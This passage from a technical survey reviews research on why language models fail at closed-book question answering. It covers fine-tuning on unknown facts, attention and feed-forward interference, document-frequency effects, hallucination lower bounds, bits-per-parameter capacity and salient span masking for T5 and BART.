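Unknown questions make up a third of the test set (and 36% of EntityQuestions as a whole) but add only about half a point to total accuracy. They account for 32 of the 56.5 points that the model missed. Almost all the rest come from questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in its 170 attempts, but not every time. A model that reliably gave every correct answer it had produced in sampling would have scored about 67% without learning any new facts.

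None of the test questions shares a subject with the training pairs. Gekhman and colleagues report that they also filtered out shared answers, but their filter removed only 2.1% of the training data. Questions whose answer is a country make up 19% of the remaining training data and nearly 2,000 of the test questions, so many answers must occur in both sets. Many of these test questions probably have what Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel classify as answer overlap only, which makes the 1.8% accuracy on Unknown questions look even lower.

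Gekhman and colleagues also fine-tuned on one category at a time. The last two columns give the accuracy on HighlyKnown and Unknown test questions after 50 passes:

| Training pairs | All questions, best checkpoint | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown, 50 passes | Unknown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
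| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 3.2% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 2.5% |

Training on Unknown pairs alone still gave 37.5% accuracy at the best checkpoint, so a model can learn what an answer should look like from questions it can't answer. After 50 passes over the training data, the same model had memorised 6,142 new facts, but it answered only 3.2% of other Unknown questions correctly and now got nearly half of the HighlyKnown ones wrong.

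But fine-tuning teaches more than the form of the answer. Training on MaybeKnown pairs gave higher overall accuracy than training on HighlyKnown pairs, mainly because accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% rather than 60.1%. Practice on facts the model half knows apparently helps it recall other facts of that kind.

Unknown pairs can also teach a model to decline to answer. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the Unknown pairs in the half-and-half set with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Further training no longer lowered that accuracy. But the model got only 36% of all the questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it must have declined some questions that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

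### Attention to the subject of the question

One explanation for the damage is that the model learns to guess from the wording of the question. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, point out that a model can answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" by recalling something about Wallock, or by giving a common occupation such as "actor". They analysed this choice in a transformer with a single layer. In simplified form, each possible answer *a* gets a score that mixes the two sources:

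$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \alpha\, S(a) + (1-\alpha)\, G(a)$$

Here *S*(*a*) is the support for the answer that the model has stored with the subject's name, *G*(*a*) is the support from the other words of the question, and α is the share of attention that goes to the name. Suppose that the name of a famous geneticist gives "geneticist" a support of 6, the name of an obscure one gives it 3, and the rest of the question gives "actor" 2. If α is 0.5, "geneticist" wins by 3 to 1 for the famous geneticist and by 1.5 to 1 for the obscure one. If α drops to 0.3, "geneticist" still wins for the famous one, by 1.8 to 1.4, but loses for the obscure one, by 0.9 to 1.4, and the model answers "actor" even though the correct fact is still in its parameters.

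Each fine-tuning step moves α towards whichever source better supports the correct answer. That source is the name for a well-known fact, but for a little-known fact it may be the question's wording, which at least points to the right type of answer. Because the wording is the same for every subject, a step on one obscure person lowers the model's attention to everyone's name in that kind of question. Ghosal and colleagues prove this for the one-layer model, and in a simulation they found that training on little-known facts did harm even though the model had seen all of them in pre-training.

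They then tested the idea on language models with 7 billion parameters. One experiment used PopQA, a dataset of questions about subjects that vary widely in popularity. The training questions all had the answer "USA", "soccer" or "actor", and the test questions all had other answers. Half of the training questions were about popular subjects, such as Chrysler, and half were about obscure ones, such as a company called Robinson. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half.

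The test and training questions share no answers, so the model's correct test answers must come from pre-training. The model scored 20.1% without fine-tuning. Training on just three answers more than doubled that score, although some of the gain may come from learning to phrase answers in the expected form. The two halves of the training set had the same answers and the same kinds of question, so these cannot explain why the scores after training on each half differed by 7 points. Ghosal and colleagues also found that Llama, a model from Meta, paid more attention to the subject's name after training on the popular half, as their theory predicts.

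*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same shift in attention. The researchers taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters the birth year, death year, university and field of study of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions. When all the training questions about one attribute, such as the university, concerned people new to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for familiar people fell by more than half. A few new facts reduced accuracy substantially if the training set had no known examples of the same attribute, but much less if it had some. This fits Ghosal and colleagues' account, since the known examples would keep drawing the model's attention back to the name.

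Two further results support a causal role for attention. The damage shrank when Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers' output during training, and also when they trained on new facts first and known facts last. When known facts made up a fifth of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model fine-tuned on known facts alone. The people in the test appeared in neither stage of fine-tuning, so the final stage can't have retaught the model about them. The facts about them had probably survived the first stage in a form that was harder to recall.

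### Evidence that the stored facts themselves change

Other experiments suggest that attention is not the main cause. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with about 44 million parameters on invented biographies, then continued with biographies of new people. Within the first few hundred steps on the new biographies, the model's knowledge of the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced how much knowledge the model had lost by the end, but didn't prevent the early drop.

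The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues also saw the same overall behaviour in a tiny network without attention that only had to link inputs to outputs. They conclude that the damage is mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold many of the model's facts.

The difference may come from the format. Zucchet and colleagues used only biographies throughout, so the model never had to respond to a new kind of prompt. Ghosal and colleagues theorize that the problem starts with question wording that the model didn't see in pre-training. Both effects could occur in QA fine-tuning, which introduces a new format and new facts together.

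Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the parts of the network separately on EntityQuestions. They fine-tuned another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown pairs, and measured its accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown questions. Accuracy peaked at about 93% once the model had learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left out the Unknown pairs.

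| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All parameters, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All parameters, Known pairs only | not taught | 95.8% |

Updating only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as updating the whole model. Updating only the attention layers did very little damage, but the model then learned almost none of the new facts. These results favour the view of Zucchet and colleagues. They don't quite rule out a change in attention, because altered feed-forward layers pass different inputs to later attention layers, which could then produce different attention patterns with the same parameters.

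Self-distillation reduced the loss to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on Known pairs and kept a frozen copy. They then trained on the full set with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}$$

The first term is the usual fine-tuning loss. The second grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets its weight. Penalising changes to the parameters worked much less well, which suggests that a small change in the parameters can do harm if it shifts the wrong predictions.

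The loss was somewhat smaller, at 11 to 12 points, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. All three models lost more on MaybeKnown facts (18 to 21 points) than on HighlyKnown ones. These losses are larger than the 2.5 points that PaLM 2-S lost on HighlyKnown questions with the natural mixture, probably in part because half of the pairs in this experiment were Unknown.

### Answering habit, capacity or interference

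Kaplan and colleagues give three possible explanations for why learning new facts would damage a model's knowledge of old ones. The first is that fine-tuning trains the model to answer whether or not it knows the fact, so it becomes more likely to guess. If so, any unfamiliar facts should do similar harm. The second is that the model's parameters have limited capacity, so new facts push out old ones. The harm should then be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. The third is interference, where the model stores similar subjects in overlapping ways, so an update for one changes its answers about the others. In that case, the harm should depend on how much the new subjects resemble the old ones.

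To compare the three, they taught the model which country each invented place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both groups had the same kinds of questions and countries, and the model learned all the new facts in each.

Accuracy on held-out real places fell by 38 or 39 points when the million added places had name-like labels, but by no more than 4 when they had random identifiers. The model could therefore store a million additional facts with hardly any loss, which is strong evidence against the capacity account, at least at this scale. Replacing the real countries with invented ones made little difference, so the damage depended on the places' names rather than the answers.

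Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by swapping one or two pieces of a name-like string for pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. They then taught it 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
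|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory explains this ordering. Suppose the network stores each fact as a link from a vector *k* for the subject to a vector *u* for the answer. A training step on a new subject with the answer *a* then changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by:

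$$\delta_y = \eta\, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way, η is the learning rate, and *ū* is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of "Greece" for Bergadena, and also for Milan in proportion to the similarity between the two names. After enough such steps, "Greece" can score higher than "Italy" for Milan. This takes more steps when the correct answer starts with a larger lead, which would explain why accuracy falls more on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones.

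The theory predicts the order of the four losses but not their size. For example, random identifiers had a similarity of 0.45 to real cities but did hardly any damage.

The answering habit is harder to rule out than capacity as an explanation. A model might learn to guess whenever a question contains an unfamiliar name, and that habit would extend to real places if the model learned it on names like "Bergadena", but not on names like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The graded results also fit this explanation, since a habit should spread more easily between names that look alike. Kaplan and colleagues say the three explanations aren't mutually exclusive. But their experiment does show that the main cause can't be a habit of answering every question regardless of what it looks like.

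### When fine-tuning improves answers about other facts

If fine-tuning only helps a model recall what it has stored, the model should improve only on held-out facts that it could already produce occasionally. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested this with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue that gives each biological term a numbered code, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". Knowing one term's code is almost no help in predicting another's, and a seven-digit number is too long to guess by chance.

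Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 terms and their codes, and tested it on 400 other terms after each of 20 passes. The model already knew the codes for 21 of the held-out terms. Of the remaining 379, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any point. Before fine-tuning, the researchers had sampled 50 answers for every term, and the correct code had appeared at least once for about 40 of the 379. Almost all the gains came from this group. At any stage of training, its terms were nearly 14 times as likely to become correct as the others, after adjusting for how often the terms and codes appear in medical papers. Because the group is small, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 43.

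Fine-tuning also introduced errors. Of 43 terms that the model got right at the start, including 22 in the training set, it later got 24 wrong at least once. Terms outside the training set were far more likely to go wrong. The counts of gains and losses are similar, but both include temporary changes, so they don't give the net result at the end of training.

Unlike these codes, many real facts can be inferred from other facts. A model that has stored a lot about a French town may answer a question about it without having seen the answer. Mehri and Schütze studied this kind of generalisation with their relabelled facts. The model's accuracy at recalling the original fact predicted success less well than a linear classifier's accuracy at reading that fact from the name. Recall accuracy correlated with success at 0.63 to 0.74, compared with about 0.9 for classifier accuracy. After controlling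 for classifier accuracy, the correlation for recall fell to between 0.40 and 0.58.

The wrong answers support the same conclusion. If a fine-tuned model gives Munich the label that stands for Asia, its wrong answer is "Asia". Such wrong answers were among the classifier's top three choices 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when Mehri and Schütze shuffled them among the subjects. They were among the original model's own top three answers 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So a model may be able to state a fact without having it in a form that fine-tuning can use. However, the test used invented labels and doesn't measure how often fine-tuning improves answers to ordinary held-out questions.

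### How far this applies to T5 and BART

All the language models in these experiments are decoder-only and were trained to predict the next token. Most of the questions came from templates, whereas the questions in Natural Questions are ones people typed into a search engine. Nobody has sorted the Natural Questions pairs by what T5 or BART knew before fine-tuning, so applying these results to that case is an inference.

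Some of the evidence is consistent with this. PaLM 2-S reached its best accuracy after roughly 240 to 480 updates (5 to 10 passes of 48 updates each), and T5 levelled off after a few hundred. BART tends to repeat training answers, even when they are wrong, as the theory of Ghosal and colleagues would also predict for a model that knew few of the facts in its training set.

But T5's accuracy on held-back questions didn't fall during the rest of its 20,000 steps. It should have fallen if many of the training pairs were Unknown to T5 and did the same damage. Overlap between the training and held-back questions may have hidden the damage. The held-back questions probably included many rewordings of training questions, so memorising a new fact would have helped T5 answer its rewordings while making other facts harder to recall. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, no subject appeared in both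 training and test, so memorising new facts couldn't raise test accuracy in this way.

Checking this would mean sorting the training pairs by what T5 knew before QA fine-tuning. The prompting method would need some changes, because a T5 model pre-trained only on unlabelled text fills gaps and doesn't answer questions from solved examples. Researchers could instead turn each pair into a sentence with the answer missing and sample what T5 puts in the gap.

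## How often a fact occurs in pre-training text, and how much a model can hold

Whether a model knows a fact depends largely on how many pre-training documents state it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted these documents for questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and found that models do badly on questions with few of them.

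### Counting the documents behind a question

Hundreds of gigabytes of text are too much to search by hand for every statement of a fact, so Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that records which people, places and things each document names. To estimate how often the text answers the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that name both Dante and Florence. If a question named several things, they used the one that occurred most often with the answer. They did this for five collections, including C4, on which T5 was trained.

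A document can name Dante and Florence without mentioning his birth, so the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A fact with ten "relevant documents" may therefore be stated in full in only three or four of them. The researchers also dropped questions with no matching documents because they suspected linker errors, so their results don't cover facts missing from the pre-training text.

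The BLOOM and GPT-Neo language models can be tested without fine-tuning, using a prompt that includes four solved examples. The largest, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion parameters, and its accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant pre-training documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000. The GPT-Neo models, which have up to 20 billion parameters, show the same pattern. Both families also show it on Natural Questions.

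Accuracy also correlates overall with the number of documents that name only the subject or only the answer. But among questions whose subject and answer occur together in fewer than five documents, those counts no longer predict accuracy, so the fame of the subject or the answer alone doesn't explain the link between accuracy and how often the two occur together.

Model size also affects accuracy, even for very common facts. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B is over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version, so small models evidently miss many common facts.

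The pattern probably holds for fine-tuned T5 models too, although none of these models is one. TriviaQA questions rank in nearly the same order by number of relevant documents in C4, T5's training text, as in the other four collections, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in BLOOM's training text is therefore generally rare in T5's too. For the same reason, Kandpal and colleagues doubt that adding more web text would help much with rare facts.

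### Whether rare questions are simply harder

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder for some reason other than rarity, such as unclear wording. They took Natural Questions items that five people had answered from the Wikipedia page and scored one person's answer against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers suggest that questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple, and that the articles about them are short.

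These people had the text in front of them, so the result shows that the questions are clear, but it doesn't show that the facts are equally easy to remember. In a more direct check, the researchers put the right paragraph in the GPT-Neo models' prompts. Accuracy rose most on the rare facts, and the models then followed roughly the human pattern. The models therefore do poorly on rare questions because they lack the facts. Rarity is also unlikely to explain why FiD, the open-book system, did worse on new questions than on repeated ones even when it had the right passage.

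### Deleting the documents and training again

To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters, one on C4 and one on a filtered copy. To make the copy, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions. This removed about 30% of C4, because some pairs of names occur together in a huge number of documents.

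The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally poorly on questions that had few. The two models had the same design and answered the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. If common facts were easy for some reason unrelated to their frequency, the second model should have kept most of its accuracy.

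The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but this doesn't remove the effect of the shorter training. Comparing the models on questions whose documents they had kept would have measured that effect. The experiment also reduces the number of documents for each fact from its original count to roughly zero, so it shows that the documents are needed, but not how much a model gains from, say, 100 documents instead of 10.

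### What happens to a rare fact in training

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, survey the explanations for such failures. They use "long-tail knowledge" more broadly than most work on question answering, to include little-used languages and dialects, the culture of regions with a small presence online, specialist fields such as rare diseases, and very recent or long-past events. They note that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

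Their first explanation concerns the size of the training signal. The average update to the parameters is a sum over facts, in which each fact counts in proportion to its frequency *p*(*f*):

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla L] = \sum_f p(f)\, \nabla L_f$$

A fact that appears in 10,000 documents contributes to training a thousand times as often as a fact that appears in 10 documents. Between two appearances of the rarer fact, updates from other text can undo what the model learned from the first. Until the model has learned the fact, its best prediction is whatever is common in similar sentences. In the survey's example, it may call someone born in eighteenth-century France a peasant.

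Models also lose accuracy because of how they represent and generate text. Tokenizers split rare names into several tokens, and models store more features than they have dimensions, so rare features overlap with common ones. Many systems discard improbable tokens when generating an answer, and these may include the correct one. T5's greedy decoding discards all but the most probable token at each step.

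Badhe and colleagues also blame training from human feedback, which can make a model decline to answer obscure questions. T5 and BART had no such training, so that training can't explain their errors.

### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. For Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size, and the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. They extended that line to estimate the size needed to match the accuracy of people or of a strong open-book system. The estimate is one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters in the paper's introduction and more than 10¹⁸ in a later passage.

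The largest model on the line had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, so both figures lie far outside the data. BLOOM was also trained on many languages but tested only in English, which probably made it look inefficient for its size.

A newer test supports the trend but casts doubt on the forecast. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and removed 89 that were flawed or ambiguous. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 points of accuracy. At a given size, accuracy rose by an estimated 0.13 points for each month later a model was released, and the true figure could be zero. On reasoning benchmarks, by contrast, small models have quickly caught up with older large ones.

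The sixth tier consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, a one-trillion-parameter model, got wrong and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 67% of them correctly. Its size is not public, but Li estimates from its overall score that it has 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters, far below a quadrillion. BLOOM was tested on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

Li's results also suggest why a straight-line fit could mislead. Accuracy within a tier follows an S-shaped curve, staying low until models reach a certain size and then climbing steeply, so a line fitted to the flat part would badly overestimate the size needed. On the third tier, models with under a billion parameters score close to zero, and the largest open models score up to 97%. Some of this steepness comes from how Li built the tiers, since the third contains questions that a 32-billion-parameter model answered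 and a 7-billion-parameter model didn't.

### Facts that occur exactly once

Kandpal's counts start at one document. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a mathematical result about facts that the training text omits, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from other facts in the way that the sum of two numbers can be worked out from a rule.

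The result relies on Alan Turing's estimate of how much a sample has missed. Suppose a collection has ten birthday notices: four for Einstein, three for Marie Curie and one each for three little-known people. Three of the ten notices state a fact that occurs exactly once, so the singleton rate is 3/10. Turing's method therefore estimates a 30% chance that the next notice will be about someone new. A sample in which many facts appear only once has probably missed many others.

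The second ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in this sense, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability occur that often, on average, in the kind of text it learned from. Such a model must leave about 30% of its probability for birthday notices it hasn't seen. It can't tell which of those are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly everything it writes in that 30% will be false. With 99% confidence, for *n* training documents:

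$$\text{false statements} \;\ge\; \text{singleton rate} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This holds for any model design, even if the training text contains no errors, but it requires far more falsehoods than facts. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term would be 300/364, or 0.82, and the inequality would be useless.

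Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays and covers questions, including the answer "I don't know". With *N* training examples, *s* for the singleton rate, *E* for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ for miscalibration, the error rate is at least:

$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

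If the training data has 100 million birthday examples, and 20% of them concern a person who occurs only once, the lower bound on a perfectly calibrated model's error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 20% in this case, so the bound could not be much higher.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the earlier inequality by changing the share of facts that occur once. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites their simulations as confirming that this share drives false statements as predicted. Miao and Kearns also reduced false statements by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it put more of its probability on facts it had learned well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theory is limited by Kalai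 and Vempala's assumption that unseen statements are, on average, equally probable. Without that assumption, the correction grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

### How far the bound applies to T5

A fine-tuned T5 does not meet several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that training examples and test questions come from the same source, but T5 learns most of its facts from web pages and is then tested on search queries. Many real facts are also partly predictable, as when a surname suggests a nationality, so a guess can do better than chance.

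T5 also isn't calibrated in the required sense, because greedy decoding always returns its top-ranked answer. This matters little, because the calibration condition is meant to exclude models that avoid errors by declining to answer or by keeping to safe subjects, and T5 has to answer every question. If a person's birthday is missing from its training text, T5's answer will be wrong 364 times out of 365, whether or not it is calibrated.

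The theorem is of limited use here because it concerns missing facts. The singleton rate is only an estimate of how many facts are missing, and a model could memorise the ones it saw once. Kalai and Vempala stress that their argument does not imply that a model must err on facts that occur several times. Yet BLOOM-176B gets more than 40% of TriviaQA questions wrong even when about 10,000 documents name both the subject and the answer. C4 probably also contained many of the facts that T5 gets wrong on Natural Questions. Such errors need another explanation, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be one.

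### Why a model guesses

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues also ask why models give a wrong answer when they could admit that they don't know. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because of how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing, so guessing is always at least as good. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines, nine score this way and give no credit for "I don't know".

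Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering when *t* is 0.5 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. It loses 3 points on average when *t* is 0.9 and the penalty is 9.

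Exact match gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer, which is zero. T5's fine-tuning didn't favour declining to answer either. If each wrong answer lost one point, a model that got 35% of Natural Questions right and the rest wrong would score −30 per 100 questions, worse than a model that never answers. On the more generous estimate that about half of T5's answers were right, it would score about zero.

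The incentive explains confident wrong answers but not low accuracy, because T5's exact-match score would be the same if it declined every question it would otherwise get wrong.

### Bits per parameter

If most of the facts were in the training text, T5 may have lacked room for them. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much room a model has in a 2024 instalment of their series on invented biographies. They measured knowledge in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Picking one university out of 300 takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole biography has a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer, which together come to:

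$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The city of work adds no information because it follows from the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about up to 20 million people. They used each model's loss on the names and facts to calculate how many bits it had learned, then divided by the number of parameters.

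With enough training, the best models of every size stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. "Enough" meant that each fact came up 1,000 times. Capacity fell when facts came up less often, and fell much further when seven eighths of the text consisted of biographies of other people, each of whom hardly ever appeared:

| Training text | Times each useful fact came up | Bits per parameter, roughly |
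|---|---|---|
| Useful biographies only | 1,000 | 2 |
| Useful biographies only | 100 | 1 |
| One eighth useful | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| One eighth useful | 300 | 0.3 |
| One eighth useful | 100 | 0.05 |
| One eighth useful, with a marker before each useful text | 100 | 0.5 |

The marker works like a web address at the top of a page, and the model learns by itself that text with this marker is worth remembering. Filler that repeated facts about the same thousand people did no harm. Web text contains a lot of harmful filler, such as serial numbers and details that occur once, so a fact that appears a hundred times in C4 may be stored much less efficiently than the clean experiments suggest.

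Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of tokens, which leave nothing to learn except the strings. They found that using a trained model shortened the description of the strings by about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the parameters' precision raised the figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. Random strings don't require a model to look up names or answer questions, so 3.6 is better read as an upper limit for facts.

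Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, challenge the idea of a fixed rate. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times. For sets of up to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each person or thing in their data had its own token, and every token needs its own row of parameters. Those rows made up 99% of the parameters in the largest model. When Basareh and colleagues counted all the parameters, the models for the six largest sets stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to the earlier figure.

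### Room in T5 and BART

Multiplying these rates by the number of parameters gives a rough capacity for each model:

| Model | At 1 bit per parameter | At 2 bits | At 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 11 billion bits | 22 billion | 40 billion |
| BART-large | 0.4 billion bits | 0.8 billion | 1.4 billion |

Nobody has measured these rates for encoder-decoder models trained to fill gaps, so the table is based on the assumption that T5 and BART store facts about as well as GPT-style models.

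Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, T5-11B could hold all of that, including the facts behind nearly every question in Natural Questions. But it would have to use little of its capacity for anything else, and each fact would have to appear about a thousand times in its training text. That text came from the general web, where rare facts appear far less often.

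If smaller models have room for more facts, it is unclear why larger models know more of the rare ones. Li assumes that capacity is the limit, and it may well be, because web text could fill any of these models with details that no benchmark covers. Larger models may instead need fewer encounters with a fact to learn it. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger models memorise their training text faster. Either explanation would make accuracy rise with size, so the benchmark scores don't distinguish between them.

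The case against limited capacity as the explanation is stronger for BART. BART could restore most of the missing answers after training on a few hundred SQuAD passages, but hardly any after training on 6,020. There is no published figure for how many bits those passages contain, but a rough estimate is possible. If a passage has 200 tokens and each takes 16 bits, enough to pick one token out of 65,536 (more than BART's vocabulary), then each passage takes 3,200 bits and the whole set about 19 million. This is a deliberate overestimate, because a model trained on English can predict many of the words, but it is still only 2.4% of BART's capacity of 0.8 billion bits.

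Storing only the answers takes much less capacity. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* lists 86,396 training questions for 19,035 passages, or about 4.5 per passage. At that rate, and at a generous 50 bits per answer, the answers for the 6,020 passages total about 1.4 million bits, less than 0.2% of BART's capacity.

After subtracting what it could restore beforehand, BART gained the equivalent of about 340 passages from the set of 547, but only about 100 from the set of 6,020. Pre-training had already used some of the room in BART's parameters, but a shortage of room should have made the amount it learned level off rather than fall. When Morris and colleagues added more data, the amount their models memorised levelled off at a maximum.

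The more likely cause is that BART wasn't trained on each passage enough times to memorize it, or that training on later passages overwrote earlier ones. A simple test would be to train BART on the 6,020 passages many more times and see whether it can then recite them.

The uniform wording of the passages is a less convincing reason for BART's failure to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single fixed version of each biography still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to it. Uniform wording harms recall rather than storage, so it better explains why BART couldn't answer questions about the passages it had learned. Too few exposures to each passage better explain why it learned so little of the larger sets.

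## Trials of changed training

Researchers have tried to raise closed-book accuracy by changing which words the model fills in during training, how many question-answer pairs it trains on, how much memory it has, and the order of training. Each trial also tests an explanation for the low accuracy. If accuracy rises when a model gets more practice on names and dates, too little practice on them was probably part of the problem. But overall scores can also rise because the model has memorized the training questions better. Among the trials on the standard benchmarks, only the one with the PAQ collection gives separate scores for questions that don't overlap with the training set.

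### Salient span masking

In salient span masking (SSM), BERT picks out Wikipedia sentences that contain a named entity or a date, and the model being trained must restore one name or date removed from each sentence. Roberts and colleagues took the method and the sentences from an open-book system, and trained T5 this way for 100,000 extra steps before fine-tuning it on question answering. T5-11B's score rose from 50.1 to 60.5 on TriviaQA's official test, but by only 3.6 points on WebQuestions and 2.2 on Natural Questions.

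To test whether the gain came from the extra sentences or from the choice of gaps, Roberts and colleagues trained T5.1.1-XXL on the same sentences with ordinary random masking. Every 10,000 steps, they fine-tuned a copy on the three datasets together and checked its accuracy on held-out questions. Random masking gave no significant improvement, so the gain depended on the choice of gaps.

SSM also resembles question answering, since the model writes a short name or date in reply to a prompt. This similarity alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point gain, because T5 needs only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning to learn to give short answers. T5 had more probably failed to learn many facts, or stored them in a form it couldn't recall, because it rarely had to produce a whole name when filling random gaps.

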